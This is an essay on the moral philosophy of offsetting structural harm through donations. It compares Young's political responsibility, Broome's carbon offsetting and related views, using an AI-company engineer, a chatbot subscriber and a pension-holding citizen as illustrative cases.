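# Can charitable giving offset individual contributions to structural harm such as AI development?

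## What it would mean to offset a contribution to structural harm

Offsetting means trying to cancel or make up for a harm one contributes to by doing something good. Air travellers pay for tree planting, some meat-eaters give to animal charities, and some people who work for AI companies or buy their products give to AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Philosophers disagree about whether offsetting ever works. The question is harder to settle when the harm comes from a system of laws, markets and habits, because it is unclear what any one person has contributed and what would make up for it.

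Three hypothetical people have different ties to AI development. An engineer at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general AI models, earns $400,000 a year and donates 10 percent. A subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot. A citizen neither works for an AI company nor pays for a chatbot, but she votes, and her pension fund holds AI shares. We will assume for now that AI development harms people, or puts them at risk, in ways that no single person or company controls. This claim is disputed, and those who accept it have different harms in mind, such as lost jobs, fraud, and accidents with very powerful systems.

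The engineer contributes her skill, and how much harm this adds depends on what would have happened without her. If the company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, her counterfactual effect (the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise) may be much smaller than her salary suggests. The subscriber contributes $240 a year in revenue, and it is hard to identify anything that would change if he stopped. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) observes that many pressing problems are like this, in that many people together produce an outcome although each action seems to make no difference to it.

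The citizen's contribution is harder to state. When her fund buys shares from another investor, the AI company receives none of the money. Corvino and Pirni (2021), in *Discharging the moral responsibility for collective unjust enrichment in the global economy*, discuss a similar case. The savings of a person they call individual X pass through an investment fund to a respectable retailer, which buys goods from a supplier that exploits its workers. Tracing her money could take X an unreasonable amount of time, so Corvino and Pirni do not fault her for failing to do it. Following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they still hold her responsible because she takes part in an economic order that makes exploitation profitable and that her government helps to maintain. By the same reasoning, the citizen would bear some responsibility for the rules under which AI companies compete even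 if her pension fund sold every share.

Each of the three could donate to charity. The engineer's donation comes to $40,000 a year, and the subscriber could give an amount equal to his subscription fee. No obvious sum would match the citizen's contribution to the harm, because most of that contribution is not money.

### Structure, harm and injustice

A social structure consists of the laws, markets, norms and habits that together determine what people in different positions can do. It can arise without anyone designing it. Jonathan Wolff, in the first chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?*, edited by Browne and McKeown (2024), adopts Young's picture of a structure as the accumulated result of many people pursuing their own projects, often without coordinating. That result opens some options to people and closes others, or attaches burdens and rewards to them. Structures tend to last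 because people usually gain by going along with them and lose by resisting. A producer in a competitive market who wants to pay above the going wage will most likely go out of business if he does.

Structural harm is harm that many people produce by acting within a structure, mostly by its accepted rules, so that nobody can trace it to one culprit. One of Wolff's examples is smoke from household fireplaces. Each household has its own good reasons to burn fuel, but together they foul the air. Wolff starts with coal, but someone might object that the coal merchants profit from the harm, so he changes the fuel to fallen wood that people collect from the forest. The smoke still does harm, but nobody sells the fuel. Wolff sees no good reason to insist that such a harm must also be an injustice.

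Structural injustice is structural harm that is also unjust. On Young's account, it exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power over them or a wide range of opportunities. Wolff prefers to treat this as one sufficient ground rather than a strict definition. He suggests that a harm may also be unjust because it falls on people already badly off, or because it wrecks plans people had reasonably made, as when a family moves to an area for its bus service and the operator then cuts the route. The harm in the smoke example would also be structural injustice if the wind carried the smoke into a poor district whose residents could not afford to leave, while the households uphill enjoyed free heat and clean air.

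Young's arguments about responsibility start from injustice, so it matters whether AI development harms everyone alike or benefits one group at another's expense. If it harms everyone alike, an argument that relies on such a gain loses some of its force, though perhaps not all. Wolff thinks people have strong reason to remedy structural harm even where it is not unjust. He would extend to those cases what Young calls political responsibility, which is forward-looking and shared with others, to change a structure one takes part in. He also welcomes Young's use of the threat of harm to define injustice. Under that definition, a structure can be unjust before anyone has suffered, which matters for AI because much of what worries people about it has not happened yet.

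### What a donation might do

The engineer's $40,000 could cancel the harm she contributes to, compensate the people harmed, or do good for someone else. John, Askell and Wilkinson illustrate the difference in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* with an example in which Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he has cancelled the harm and nobody is hurt. If it lands and he pays her hospital bills and helps her around the house, he has compensated her, though she has still had a broken foot. If he ignores Gemma and gives to charity, he has done some good for somebody else. John and colleagues divide this last case by whether the good resembles the harm, as it would if he gave to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet but not if he gave to UNICEF.

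If the engineer gave money to workers who lost their jobs to AI, that would be compensation, provided that her company's products contributed to the loss. Money for malaria nets would be unrelated good. A grant to AI safety researchers is harder to classify. Suppose the research stops another company's model from helping a fraudster. It protects that fraudster's targets, but the people endangered by her own company's models are no safer than before. Such a grant belongs with the bricklayers' charity, though she may well think of it as catching the brick.

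Her own description fits better if she fears a single catastrophe that threatens everybody. Her work then adds to the same risk that her donation reduces. Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, discusses cases like this, in which a person adds to a harm and also reduces that same harm by at least as much. He thinks such acts are often permissible, but he denies that the person has thereby prevented her own act from doing harm.

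In *Can we offset immorality?*, Amanda Askell (2016) counts as an offset only what the donor would not have done otherwise. Suppose the engineer would give away a tenth of any salary, and her next-best job pays $150,000. She would have given $15,000 in that job, so at most $25,000 of her current donation can count as an offset.

Foerster adds in *Moral Offsetting* that it must be possible to do the good without doing the harm. The subscriber easily meets this condition, since he could give $240 and cancel his subscription. The engineer meets it only if she could give the same $40,000 on the smaller salary. If she could not, her case is closer to one that Foerster excludes, in which a rescuer has to step on a bystander's foot to reach five people in danger. The rescue doesn't offset the harm to the bystander, because the rescuer could not have reached the five without causing it. Someone who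 takes a harmful job because it pays enough to fund a great deal of good is relying on the same kind of justification as the rescuer, which needs a separate defence.

Foerster's usage is also narrower because he requires that some harm remain after the good deed. Otherwise, a parent who drops a child off at soccer practice and later picks her up would count as offsetting. By his definition, catching the brick is not an offset, but John and colleagues do count it as one. Their wider usage is more convenient here because many people who buy offsets believe they are cancelling a harm.

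### Zero net harm and a discharged responsibility

Net harm is the harm a person causes minus the harm the same person prevents or undoes. Those harmed and those helped can be different. In Askell's example, someone eats a steak, which does 10 units of expected harm to a future cow, and then gives $50 to an animal charity, which creates 50 units of wellbeing, presumably for other animals, so total wellbeing rises. Askell points out that if the total is what makes this acceptable, the donor might as well give $30 to a charity for humans that creates the same 50 units.

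Effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good, often go further. They say that someone with a budget for doing good should spend all of it where it does the most good, without trying to match it to particular harms. *donation offsets for chatgpt plus subscriptions*, a forum post about people in the subscriber's position, grants that this objection has some force. The post keeps the idea of offsets anyway, partly because noticing when one is contributing to a harm is useful.

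Whether someone has discharged a responsibility is a separate question. A person discharges a responsibility by doing what it requires, and then owes nothing more on that account. A responsibility does not necessarily require a particular total.

Suppose the engineer's work adds 10 units of expected harm a year and her donation to AI safety removes 10, so her net harm is zero. She keeps her job, her company competes under the same laws as before, and recruiters make the next engineer the same offer. She has met her responsibility if it was only to leave people no worse off in total, but she has done nothing toward any responsibility to help change the conditions under which AI companies compete.

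Thomas Pogge, a philosopher of global justice, argues that affluent people have two duties, which the offsetting arithmetic combines into one sum. On his account, as Lenczewska and Yuan describe it in *Global Poverty, Structural Change, and Role-Ideals*, they must avoid contributing further to unjust structures, which they can do by promoting structural change, and they must also compensate for the harm. If AI development is unjust in the relevant sense, the engineer's donation may satisfy neither duty, because she is still contributing and her money went to researchers rather than to the people harmed. Even if money would do the most good elsewhere, a donor can still owe something to those she has wronged. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* (2016) allows that people should sometimes direct limited resources away from those they have wronged, but holds that they will generally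 have remaining obligations to them.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the engineer donates nothing and spends her evenings organising colleagues behind a bill to regulate the industry, and the bill fails. Her net harm is still 10 units. Corvino and Pirni favour a deontological standard for this kind of collective action, under which it matters whether a person did her part and not only what the campaign achieved. By that standard, she may have done what political action required of her. But she still profits from an unjust order, and they think people in her position must also give up such gains through a global scheme of redistribution.

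Under some moral theories, the two questions are the same. Foerster describes a version of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, on which everything a person does is permissible so long as her acts over a lifetime together do enough good. Someone who accepts this can judge the engineer's moral position from her total alone. Most of the disagreement about offsetting structural harm is over whether the total settles the matter or whether she could bring it to zero and still owe something.

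Liability is responsibility for a particular past harm, and it can call for blame, punishment or compensation. Foerster distinguishes the claim that a good deed makes an otherwise wrong act permissible from the claim that it leaves the person morally no worse than if she had done neither. He defends the second claim even if the act stays wrong, but only where the donor cares at least partly about those she helps and not just about clearing her own record. Both claims presuppose an act that would be wrong or blameworthy without the donation. Structural harm may involve no such act. Wolff, like Young, thinks that many participants contribute so little, and act so much like everyone else, that it would be strange to blame them. The subscriber may therefore have no guilt to offset but still share responsibility for the structure he pays into.

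Four positions have grown up around these questions.

- Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, holds that people who take part in an unjust structure share a responsibility to remedy it which they can discharge only through collective action, so a private donation that leaves the structure as it was cannot discharge it.
- John Broome, whom John and colleagues quote on greenhouse gases, holds that a person who successfully offsets all her emissions does no harm by them and therefore no injustice.
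- Pogge, whom the Carnegie Council (2005) quotes, holds that people who uphold and profit from unjust rules should understand their giving as compensation to those whom the rules harm, and not as help.
- Askell holds that people may at best offset trivial wrongs, and that serious ones are almost never the sort of thing a later good deed can make up for.

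## The view that giving leaves the harmful structure in place

Young developed her view of responsibility for unjust structures from the cases of a tenant who cannot find an apartment and the factories that make cheap clothes.

### Sandy and the sweatshops

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her apartment building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to move. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses and would like to live closer to work, but most of the housing near the mall is single-family homes, and the few apartments are too expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from her job and puts her savings into a down payment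 on a car. Then she learns that the apartment requires a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she may become homeless.

Nobody in the story has treated Sandy badly. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to arrange meetings for her. The landlord could have refused to sell her old building, but neither law nor custom expects that. Affluent young professionals want to live downtown, which gives investors a reason to finance condominiums, though neither group means to displace anyone. Young still thinks Sandy suffers an injustice. Unlike a lightning strike, the shortage of affordable housing behind her trouble is a predictable result of how people ordinarily build, finance, regulate and buy homes in an American city.

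Sandy contributes to the shortage herself. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because people around her think suburbs are more comfortable than the city. When many people act on that belief, shops and good schools follow them, and the neighbourhoods they leave get worse.

Young applied the same reasoning to clothing in a talk summarised in Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004). She described factories of around 100 workers, mostly girls under sixteen, who work at least twelve hours a day, six days a week, for much less than the legal minimum wage. Employers fire or beat workers who try to organise, and in a few cases have killed them. A chain of contractors usually connects the factory to the company that owns the logo. Shoppers are further away still, and many assume that the contractors or the local government must be responsible.

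Unlike Sandy's case, this one has obvious culprits. A manager who has an organiser beaten is guilty, and Young would hold him to account. But convicting him would not change the demand for cheap clothes or the rules of the export zones where many of these factories operate, in which governments relax labour standards to attract foreign currency. Young therefore thinks that shoppers in rich countries are also partly responsible for the conditions in the factories, even though they took no part in the beatings.

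### Liability and political responsibility

To hold someone liable for a harm, we normally have to show that they caused it voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. They can escape liability by showing that they were forced or had a good excuse for not knowing. Young also includes strict liability, under which a person or institution is liable for a harm without being at fault, for instance because a subordinate caused it. In either case, we treat the harm as a past event that departed from an acceptable normal state. Punishment or compensation is meant to restore that state, and finding the culprit usually clears the other suspects.

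This does not help much with Sandy, because the normal state of affairs harms her. Young keeps liability for particular wrongs, such as a landlord's discrimination against a tenant. For the shortage as a whole, she proposes political responsibility, which people have because their actions help keep the unjust processes going. It carries no blame, and punishing a discriminating landlord doesn't release the home buyers from it. Young takes her sense of "political" from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, and it covers any collective effort to shape public institutions, not only through legislation.

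Someone who wants to offset her contribution needs to know how large it is. Young, following the philosopher Larry May, holds that each participant is personally responsible in part for the outcome, but that no one can isolate the part each has played. She also writes that political responsibility "seeks less to reckon debts than to bring about results". Someone can fulfil a duty by doing what a rule specifies, but a responsibility, as Young uses the word, requires a person to try to bring about an outcome and leaves her considerable discretion over how. A person can obey every moral rule and still fail in her responsibility if the outcome was feasible and she did not achieve it.

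Young limits this discretion by requiring that people join with others, so the engineer at the AI company may not be free to choose to donate instead. Her wording varies, though. At the end of the 2003 lecture she says that people can "best" discharge political responsibility through collective action. In the 2004 talk, as the Carnegie Council quotes her, she says they can "only" discharge it that way, and she keeps "only" in her later writing. If collective action is merely the best way, a donation might be an inferior way of meeting the responsibility, but if it is the only way, a donation fails unless giving money is itself a form of joining in.

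Young expected the objection that her view makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She answered that people should give more weight to grave and widespread violations of basic rights, and then consider their own position. In the lecture, this means considering their connection, power, privilege and interest. In the 2004 talk, she replaced connection with collective ability.

Young asks people who cannot respond to every injustice to concentrate on those where they have the power to influence the outcome. A zoning official can do more about housing than a tenant can. Powerful people often prefer things as they are, so Young also asks those with less power to put pressure on them. Some people are privileged by a structure without having much influence over it. Affluent renters are in this position, and Young asks more of them because they could adapt to a fairer housing market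 without serious hardship. Those whom a structure harms have the greatest interest in changing it, and they often understand it best. Sandy therefore shares the responsibility, and her views should carry particular weight in any campaign. People who are neither powerful nor privileged may still have collective ability if they can mobilise others through a group with the resources to organise, such as a union.

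Under Young's criteria, the engineer would have a good deal of responsibility, because she is highly paid and has colleagues she could organise. Her power inside the company is less certain. At the 2004 talk, an IBM employee told Young that she knew of no part of her company with a mandate to deal with injustices in production. Young replied that some corporations had ethics offices, but that the pressure to address such matters came mostly from outside.

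The considerations can also conflict. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, agrees with critics who find them too vague, and gives the example of countries that export fossil fuels. These countries have a great deal of power over climate change but little financial interest in stopping it. Young saw this problem and answered that others must press the powerful to act, but this does not settle how much the exporters themselves owe.

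### The argument against donations

With this account of responsibility in place, the argument that a donation cannot offset structural harm has four steps.

1. Someone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for that injustice.
2. This responsibility requires her to join with others in changing those processes.
3. A donation relieves some of the effects of the injustice and leaves the processes running.
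4. So a donation does not discharge the responsibility.

Young states the first two steps. Her 2004 lecture does not discuss donations, and the closest it comes is a remark that "aid-oriented paternalism" casts people as nothing more than victims. The claim that donations leave structures unchanged comes from critics of effective altruism, and Lenczewska and Yuan bring several of these critics together in their work on global poverty. They think that a donor who concentrates on how many lives she can save will go from one crisis to the next without looking at what keeps causing them. They conclude that charitable giving is not a sufficient response to poverty, which is compatible with its being part of the response.

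Suppose a couple who bought a condominium in Sandy's old building hear about her and pay her deposit. Sandy and her children now have a home, and the couple have done more for her than most activists ever will. But the next tenant whose building is sold will face the same rents near the mall, two-year wait for a subsidy and demand for three months' rent. If the couple's responsibility was to help change those conditions, paying the deposit has not fulfilled it. It is less clear whether giving the money to a group that campaigns for affordable housing would.

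Withdrawing from the process may not be enough either. As Beck reads Young, people who avoid clothes made in sweatshops still share responsibility for the sweatshops. On that reading, the citizen would still share responsibility for AI development if her pension fund sold its shares. Young's view therefore differs from views on which people should aim to stop contributing or to offset their contributions.

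### Pushing for change through a job

Brian Berkey, a philosopher who defends effective altruism, thinks that this emphasis on structures asks too little of well-off people. In the passage that Lenczewska and Yuan quote, he complains that it allows the well-off to spend large sums on their own projects without much worry, as long as they vote for the right candidates, attend rallies and perhaps give something to political causes. He also objects that philosophers who stress structural injustice tend to make only moderate demands on individuals. Lenczewska and Yuan think his underlying difficulty is that people can rarely trace how their actions affect a structure, and so cannot tell what they are supposed to do.

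The reply relies on a different account of responsibility. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, argues that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, for instance as parents, colleagues, employers and citizens. Structures consist of many small, everyday interactions between people in these roles, who can also change how they interact. Zheng thinks that performing a role well includes using it to push against injustice. A good teacher, for example, would not simply pass on an unfair way of sorting pupils. Zheng expects structures to change when people throughout the system push at the limits of their roles.

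Lenczewska and Yuan argue that this makes the view more demanding than Berkey supposes, because a person is an employee, a parent or a consumer for most of her waking life, while a rally takes only an afternoon. This is a good answer to Berkey's complaint about effort but a weaker one to the complaint about money, because the engineer could spend every working day arguing for stricter safety tests and still keep her whole salary. Lenczewska and Yuan mention donating to the right charities as one thing an ordinary citizen can do, but they do not say how much she should give.

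Lenczewska and Yuan point out that roles already carry expectations about what individuals should do. People know roughly how a conscientious consumer, an informed voter or a fair employer would act, even when they cannot measure the results. Zheng's account relies on pressure from throughout the system, however, so it faces a difficulty if only one person makes the effort. Lenczewska and Yuan reply that even one person's effort can count as structural change on a very modest scale, and that this person's responsibility includes encouraging others to join. In an example they borrow from Zheng, a middle-class parent sends a child to a segregated school, because a school with even a handful of middle-class families is less likely to be neglected.

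People also disagree about what a role requires. The engineer's manager may think a good engineer helps release a powerful AI model on time, while a colleague may think a good engineer refuses to work on it. Zheng acknowledges that her model does not settle which of several competing ideals of a role is right. Lenczewska and Yuan try to fill this gap with the political philosopher John Rawls's account of moral development. A child first obeys adults she trusts, then learns to cooperate and see things from other people's points of view, and may finally come to act on principles of justice for their own sake. Someone who reaches the last stage would ask whether she is performing her role in a way that is just to everyone it affects. This explains how the engineer might come to care about that question, but not whether she should release the AI model, refuse to work on it or resign, because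 people who accept the same principles can disagree about which of these does the most for justice.

Lenczewska and Yuan's answer to Berkey also makes it harder for them to maintain that donations leave structures in place. To show that individuals can change structures, they define structural change broadly, as any lasting change in the distribution of power and opportunities among a set of people, even in a single village. Suppose a donor pays for the girls of one village to finish school. Twenty years later, the women there may own businesses and sit on the council. By this definition, the donation may well have changed a structure. Lenczewska and Yuan could adopt a narrower definition that excludes the village school, but it might also exclude the employer who treats her staff fairly, whom they need as an example of what one person can do.

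### Who has the responsibility

The philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr rejects the argument's claim that participants share responsibility for an injustice. He reads Young as holding that a person shares a responsibility to challenge an unjust process if and only if she takes part in it. In his view, taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing that responsibility.

To show that it is not necessary, Gunnemyr uses a case from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. Parents in poor parts of Southeast Asia sell their teenage daughters to brothels in Thailand, and the girls must work there until the owner decides they have repaid their price with interest. If a group of people who have nothing to do with this trade could greatly reduce it with little sacrifice, it seems they would have a responsibility to do so, much as a passer-by has a responsibility to save a drowning child. Campaigners against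 the trade in rhino horn, most of whom have presumably never bought any, also think they are responsible for opposing it.

McKeown answers that the global economy connects everybody, so there are hardly any outsiders. But then buying bread at the local supermarket would make someone responsible for brothels in Thailand, which is much less plausible than Young's original claim about people who buy clothes from sweatshops. Gunnemyr adds that outsiders are still possible. If researchers learned of an injustice on an island with no ties to the rest of the world, and could help end it cheaply and with the islanders' cooperation, it would be odd for them to refuse because they had never traded with the island.

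Gunnemyr also finds a tension within Young's view. Her considerations about power, privilege, interest and collective ability all concern what a person is able to do, and they largely determine what that person ought to do. He sees no good reason why ability should matter so much to what a responsibility requires and not at all to whether someone has it.

The argument that participation is not sufficient for responsibility begins with the girls in the brothels. They take part in the process that enslaves them, and Young expects victims to share in the responsibility. But some brothel owners lock the girls up and hurt those who refuse to work, so it would be absurd to expect them to organise. Young could reply that people can choose how, and perhaps when, to carry out their responsibilities, but some of the girls may never get a chance. Gunnemyr would excuse people who have no reasonable opportunity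 to act. By contrast, a garment worker who could join a union has a responsibility to act. If losing her job would leave her family hungry, her responsibility to them outweighs it.

With these changes, the first step would be that someone who takes part in an unjust process and has a reasonable opportunity to challenge it has a strong reason to do so, although other reasons can outweigh it. The argument would still apply to the engineer, who has such opportunities and is unlikely to go hungry, but it might not apply to a colleague whose visa depends on the job.

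Gunnemyr's positive proposal causes more trouble for the argument. He suggests that participation only seems to create responsibility because participants usually have other features that do create it. They may have helped to cause the injustice, be to blame for it, benefit from it, be able to reduce it, or have community ties to the people who suffer from it. For Young, participants have to work for structural change because they help to reproduce the structure. Gunnemyr's grounds do not all support that conclusion. If the engineer is responsible because she profits from an injustice, perhaps she should give up the profit. If she is responsible because she is able to help, and she has more money than anything else to offer, a donation may be the obvious way to help. Someone who accepts his grounds therefore needs a separate reason to think that only collective action can meet the responsibility.

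### Guilt for failing to act

Young did not want to blame people for their part in structural injustice, partly because people who feel accused tend to defend themselves or accuse somebody else. A campaign for affordable housing, for example, needs the cooperation of the landlords and buyers it would be accusing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Young's view cannot exclude guilt for long. Suppose the subscriber has a responsibility this year to help change the rules under which AI companies compete, and he does nothing. By the end of the year he has failed to meet that responsibility, and it is hard to see why nobody may blame him.

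In her last book, Young allowed that we should criticise people who do nothing or too little, but she did not call this blame. Beck sides with Nussbaum and finds it unclear why such criticism could never amount to blame. He accepts that no single action is compulsory, so blaming someone for missing a particular march would normally be unreasonable, but blaming her for doing nothing can be reasonable. He also doubts that blame is as counterproductive as Young feared. He argues that most people now know about sweatshops and climate change, and that the more common problem is indifference, which blame may counter better than gentle words. Beck acknowledges that this is an empirical question and offers no data.

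Young could accept Nussbaum's point and keep most of her own view. Gunnemyr compares the case to a new chief executive who inherits a company in financial trouble. She did not cause the trouble, but it is now her job to deal with it, and the shareholders can blame her if she ignores it. Similarly, a person can be responsible for an unjust structure without being guilty, and can become guilty by neglecting that responsibility. The subscriber may therefore become guilty even though his subscription made no difference to anyone. His donations would be a defence only if they were a way of fulfilling his responsibility, which is the point in dispute.

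Beck also thinks that Young was wrong to cite Arendt in support of separating guilt from responsibility. Arendt did write that where everyone is guilty, nobody is, but she was objecting to Germans who declared the whole nation guilty after the war and so hid the guilt of those who had done something. She also rejected what she called the cog theory, on which people are replaceable parts of a system and so bear no personal responsibility for its crimes. The engineer's work is hardly comparable to the crimes Arendt had in mind, but an engineer who says that the company would have hired someone else is relying on a mild version of the cog theory. Being replaceable may reduce the engineer's counterfactual effect, but Arendt would not have accepted that it settles what the engineer is responsible for.

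Beck replaces Young's two models with two forms of responsibility, distinguished by what a person must act upon. Interactional responsibility concerns how she treats the people she deals with directly, within the existing structure. Structural responsibility requires action aimed at changing that structure. People can be to blame for neglecting either. Beck also says more than Young about organisations, which can bear both forms. He thinks large companies' most important structural responsibility is to stop sabotaging laws that would correct an injustice. Individuals can act through their ties to such organisations, as employees or shareholders. If the engineer's company were lobbying against a sensible safety law, she could meet part of her structural responsibility by organising colleagues to oppose the lobbying.

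Meeting one of these responsibilities does not release a person from the other. This gives Beck a better answer to Berkey's complaint about money than the one Lenczewska and Yuan give. Someone who attends every rally may still owe help to particular people, and that help may well be expensive. The point also makes the case against offsetting more exact. The engineer may fully meet an interactional responsibility by donating to people her company's products have harmed, but she would still have her structural responsibility.

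Beck does not think this is true of every donation. He imagines giving to an organisation that feeds and shelters local homeless people and also campaigns for affordable housing. If he gives with both purposes in mind, he thinks he meets both responsibilities at once, because supporting the campaign is a way of joining others in it. Beck says that nobody takes structural responsibility by accident, so a donor who cared only about the shelter would not have taken it, even if her money happened to pay for the campaign that changed the law. He expects donations that serve both purposes to be the exception, but he gives no evidence of how common they are.

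## The view that a cancelled contribution does no harm

Young's argument assumes that the engineer still contributes to the harm after she donates. John Broome denies this for greenhouse gases, because he thinks people can pay to reduce their contribution to zero.

### A flight and an equal removal

In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) distinguishes duties of goodness from duties of justice. Goodness requires people to improve the world, but they don't owe this to anyone in particular. Justice includes a duty not to harm, which people owe to each individual they might harm. A surgeon who killed a healthy visitor and used the organs to save five patients would improve the world but wrong the visitor.

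Broome thinks that most people in rich countries breach this duty when they emit greenhouse gas. He relies on a rough calculation by David Frame of Victoria University in New Zealand that a person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in her lifetime. Those emissions will shorten other people's lives by some months in total. Broome cannot say exactly when harm becomes unjust, but he lists features that suggest it is. Emitters do serious harm, knowingly and mostly for their own benefit, to people who do them little harm in return, and they could easily avoid it. If the engineer's work does harm, much of this list applies to her too, although changing jobs would cut her salary by $250,000.

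Emitters can easily avoid the harm because offsets are cheap. In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) gives the example of his own return flight from London to Montreal. An online calculator put his emissions at the equivalent of 2.09 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and he could buy an offset for £14.61. Offsets of this kind usually pay for efficient cookstoves in poorer countries.

1. The flight adds 2.09 tonnes to the atmosphere.
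2. The new stoves burn less fuel, which keeps out 2.09 tonnes that would otherwise have gone in.
3. The atmosphere therefore holds as much greenhouse gas as if Elson had stayed at home and bought no offset.
4. Climate harm depends on how much gas the atmosphere holds, so the flight and the offset together do none.
5. Elson has therefore done nobody an injustice by his emissions.

Broome distinguishes offsetting from compensation. Someone could compensate future victims by investing money for them, and he cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that $7.40 a tonne would be enough if it earned 5.5 percent a year. But the victims are a large part of the world's population over a long period, so no one could pay each of them, and no one knows how much harm a tonne does. A person who buys offsets needs to know only how many tonnes to remove. Broome expects offsetting to cost a few hundred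 dollars a year, at about $10 a tonne.

Broome thinks individuals can best help solve climate change through political action to make governments do what they should. He treats this as a separate, civic duty and does not claim that offsetting will solve the problem. He and Young agree that someone with no net emissions may still have political work to do. Young thinks people have this work because they take part in an unjust process, while Broome thinks they have it because they are citizens. On Broome's view, offsetting cannot release them from this work, but leaving it unfinished does not mean the offset failed.

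### When the arithmetic works

The calculation depends on measuring both what the plane adds and what the stoves prevent in tonnes. It also depends on greenhouse gases from jets and cooking fires all going into one atmosphere. Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, mentions a contrasting case from the philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, in which someone adds a toxin to one river and removes toxin from another. The quantities may balance, but people living by the first river now have a higher risk of cancer. Greenpeace objected that once a tonne of greenhouse gas is in the air, no offset can stop it from changing the climate. Broome replied that the climate does not change if another tonne comes out at the same time.

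The removal must also be one that would not have happened anyway, a condition called additionality. Elson imagines paying for a tree in Wales that a new Welsh government would have planted two months later. He would then have bought two months of growth instead of the century he needed. Similarly, if half the households would have bought new stoves without his money, the offset prevents only about 1.05 tonnes of emissions, which cancels half of what his flight emitted.

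Baras's *Carbon Offsetting* lists further ways an offset can fall short. If a donor protects one forest, loggers may cut down another. Trees rot and return most of their carbon to the air within a hundred years or so, whereas fossil carbon would have stayed underground for another 100 million years or more. Most offsets also take effect some time after the emission. Baras reports that Lufthansa has charged €770 a tonne for an immediate reduction and €20 for one that comes ten years later. At the higher price, offsetting the Montreal flight would cost about €1,600. Baras thinks buying extra could in principle make up for all these shortfalls, but that it is hard to know how much extra to buy.

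Elson answers that critics ask more of offsets than of staying at home. A passenger who stays at home can't show that the airline burned less fuel, because the plane would almost certainly have flown without him. His decision matters mainly as a market signal, since ticket sales help keep a route open, just as offset sales help keep an offsetting scheme in business. This is a good reply to people who trust staying at home because its effects seem certain. But if the plane would have flown anyway, it is unclear whether Elson had 2.09 tonnes to offset.

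### From carbon to other harms

Foerster begins with a case much like Askell's steak-eater. Jeff used to avoid meat, but he works out that a $200 donation to animal charities would prevent as much harm as a year of eating meat causes. He now eats meat and gives $200 a year more than he otherwise would.

Jeff's harm and his donation can be measured in a rough common unit, and the donation is additional. But they don't affect a shared pool, because the charity does nothing for the particular animals that suffer to feed him. Broome could say that a person who flies and offsets the emissions harms nobody, but Jeff clearly harms some animals and helps others. Vacchablogga's *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) accordingly treats the two practices as analogous only in some respects. To defend Jeff, we need the further claim that enough good can make up for a harm that still happens. Foerster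 defends a version of that claim, but few people would extend it to murder.

Some harms from AI development resemble those from carbon emissions, and others resemble Jeff's. A single catastrophe that threatens everybody is like carbon, and its probability can serve as the common unit. If the engineer's work raises the probability by one in a billion and her donation lowers it by one in a billion, everybody faces the same risk as they would have without her. The donation must pay for research that nobody else would have funded, and the research must be ready in time. If these conditions hold, Broome's argument applies to her about as well as it does to the flyer.

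This view does not apply to lost jobs or fraud, because the people the engineer's safety grant protects are usually not the people her company's products harm. The grant might do more good than the products do harm, but she would still need Foerster's kind of defence.

### Harm that falls on someone else

Even with carbon, net emissions of zero can leave somebody worse off. Stefánsson points out that the weather is very sensitive to small changes in the atmosphere. A Sunday drive might cause a storm, and the driver's offset might later prevent a drought. The storm's victims get nothing from the offset. If the driver owed each of them a duty not to harm them, he cannot fulfil it by sparing other people from a drought.

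Buying the offset long before the drive does not help, because the drive may still cause the storm. Stefánsson allows an exception, though hardly any real offsets fit it. If your neighbour is about to drive the same circuit as you in a similar car, paying him to stay at home might prevent the very harm that you would have caused.

Elson explains the problem by imagining three people who might be hit by tornadoes. In his simplified version of the case, whether each person is hit depends on what a traveller does.

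| The traveller's choice | Jessica, 2027 | Sumaiya, 2057 | Alex, 2087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | Safe | Tornado | Safe |
| Flies and spends £14.61 on a cocktail | Tornado | Safe | Tornado |
| Flies and spends £14.61 on an offset | Tornado | Safe | Safe |

The offset brings the number of tornadoes back from two to one, but the one that remains hits Jessica instead of Sumaiya. Elson accepts that offsets shift harm in this way but denies that this is unjust. He admits that if Teresa pulls his cat's tail, she can't make up for it by paying a friend not to pull her own cat's tail. But Teresa knows which cat she is hurting, while the traveller has no idea who Jessica is. As far as he can tell, each person's chance of being in a tornado is the same whether he stays at home or flies and offsets. Elson thinks everybody could reasonably accept his flying and offsetting, since it exposes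 nobody to extra risk.

Elson also denies that the traveller disturbs some natural distribution of harm. Suppose a teacher learns that an air-conditioning unit above one of his students is about to explode, and he can't warn anyone. If he knew which unit it was, he would wrong another student by asking them to move under it. But suppose he doesn't know, and the class is playing musical chairs. If he lets the music run for another 30 seconds, he will probably change who gets hurt, but he wrongs nobody. Elson thinks the climate is like the game, because even a trip to the supermarket can change where a tornado strikes. Baras agrees that people who removed more greenhouse gas than they emitted would still change who suffers, so this cannot be an objection to offsets in particular.

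According to Elson, Broome now holds something closer to this view. The defence used to be that the traveller harms nobody, and now it is only that he raises nobody's risk.

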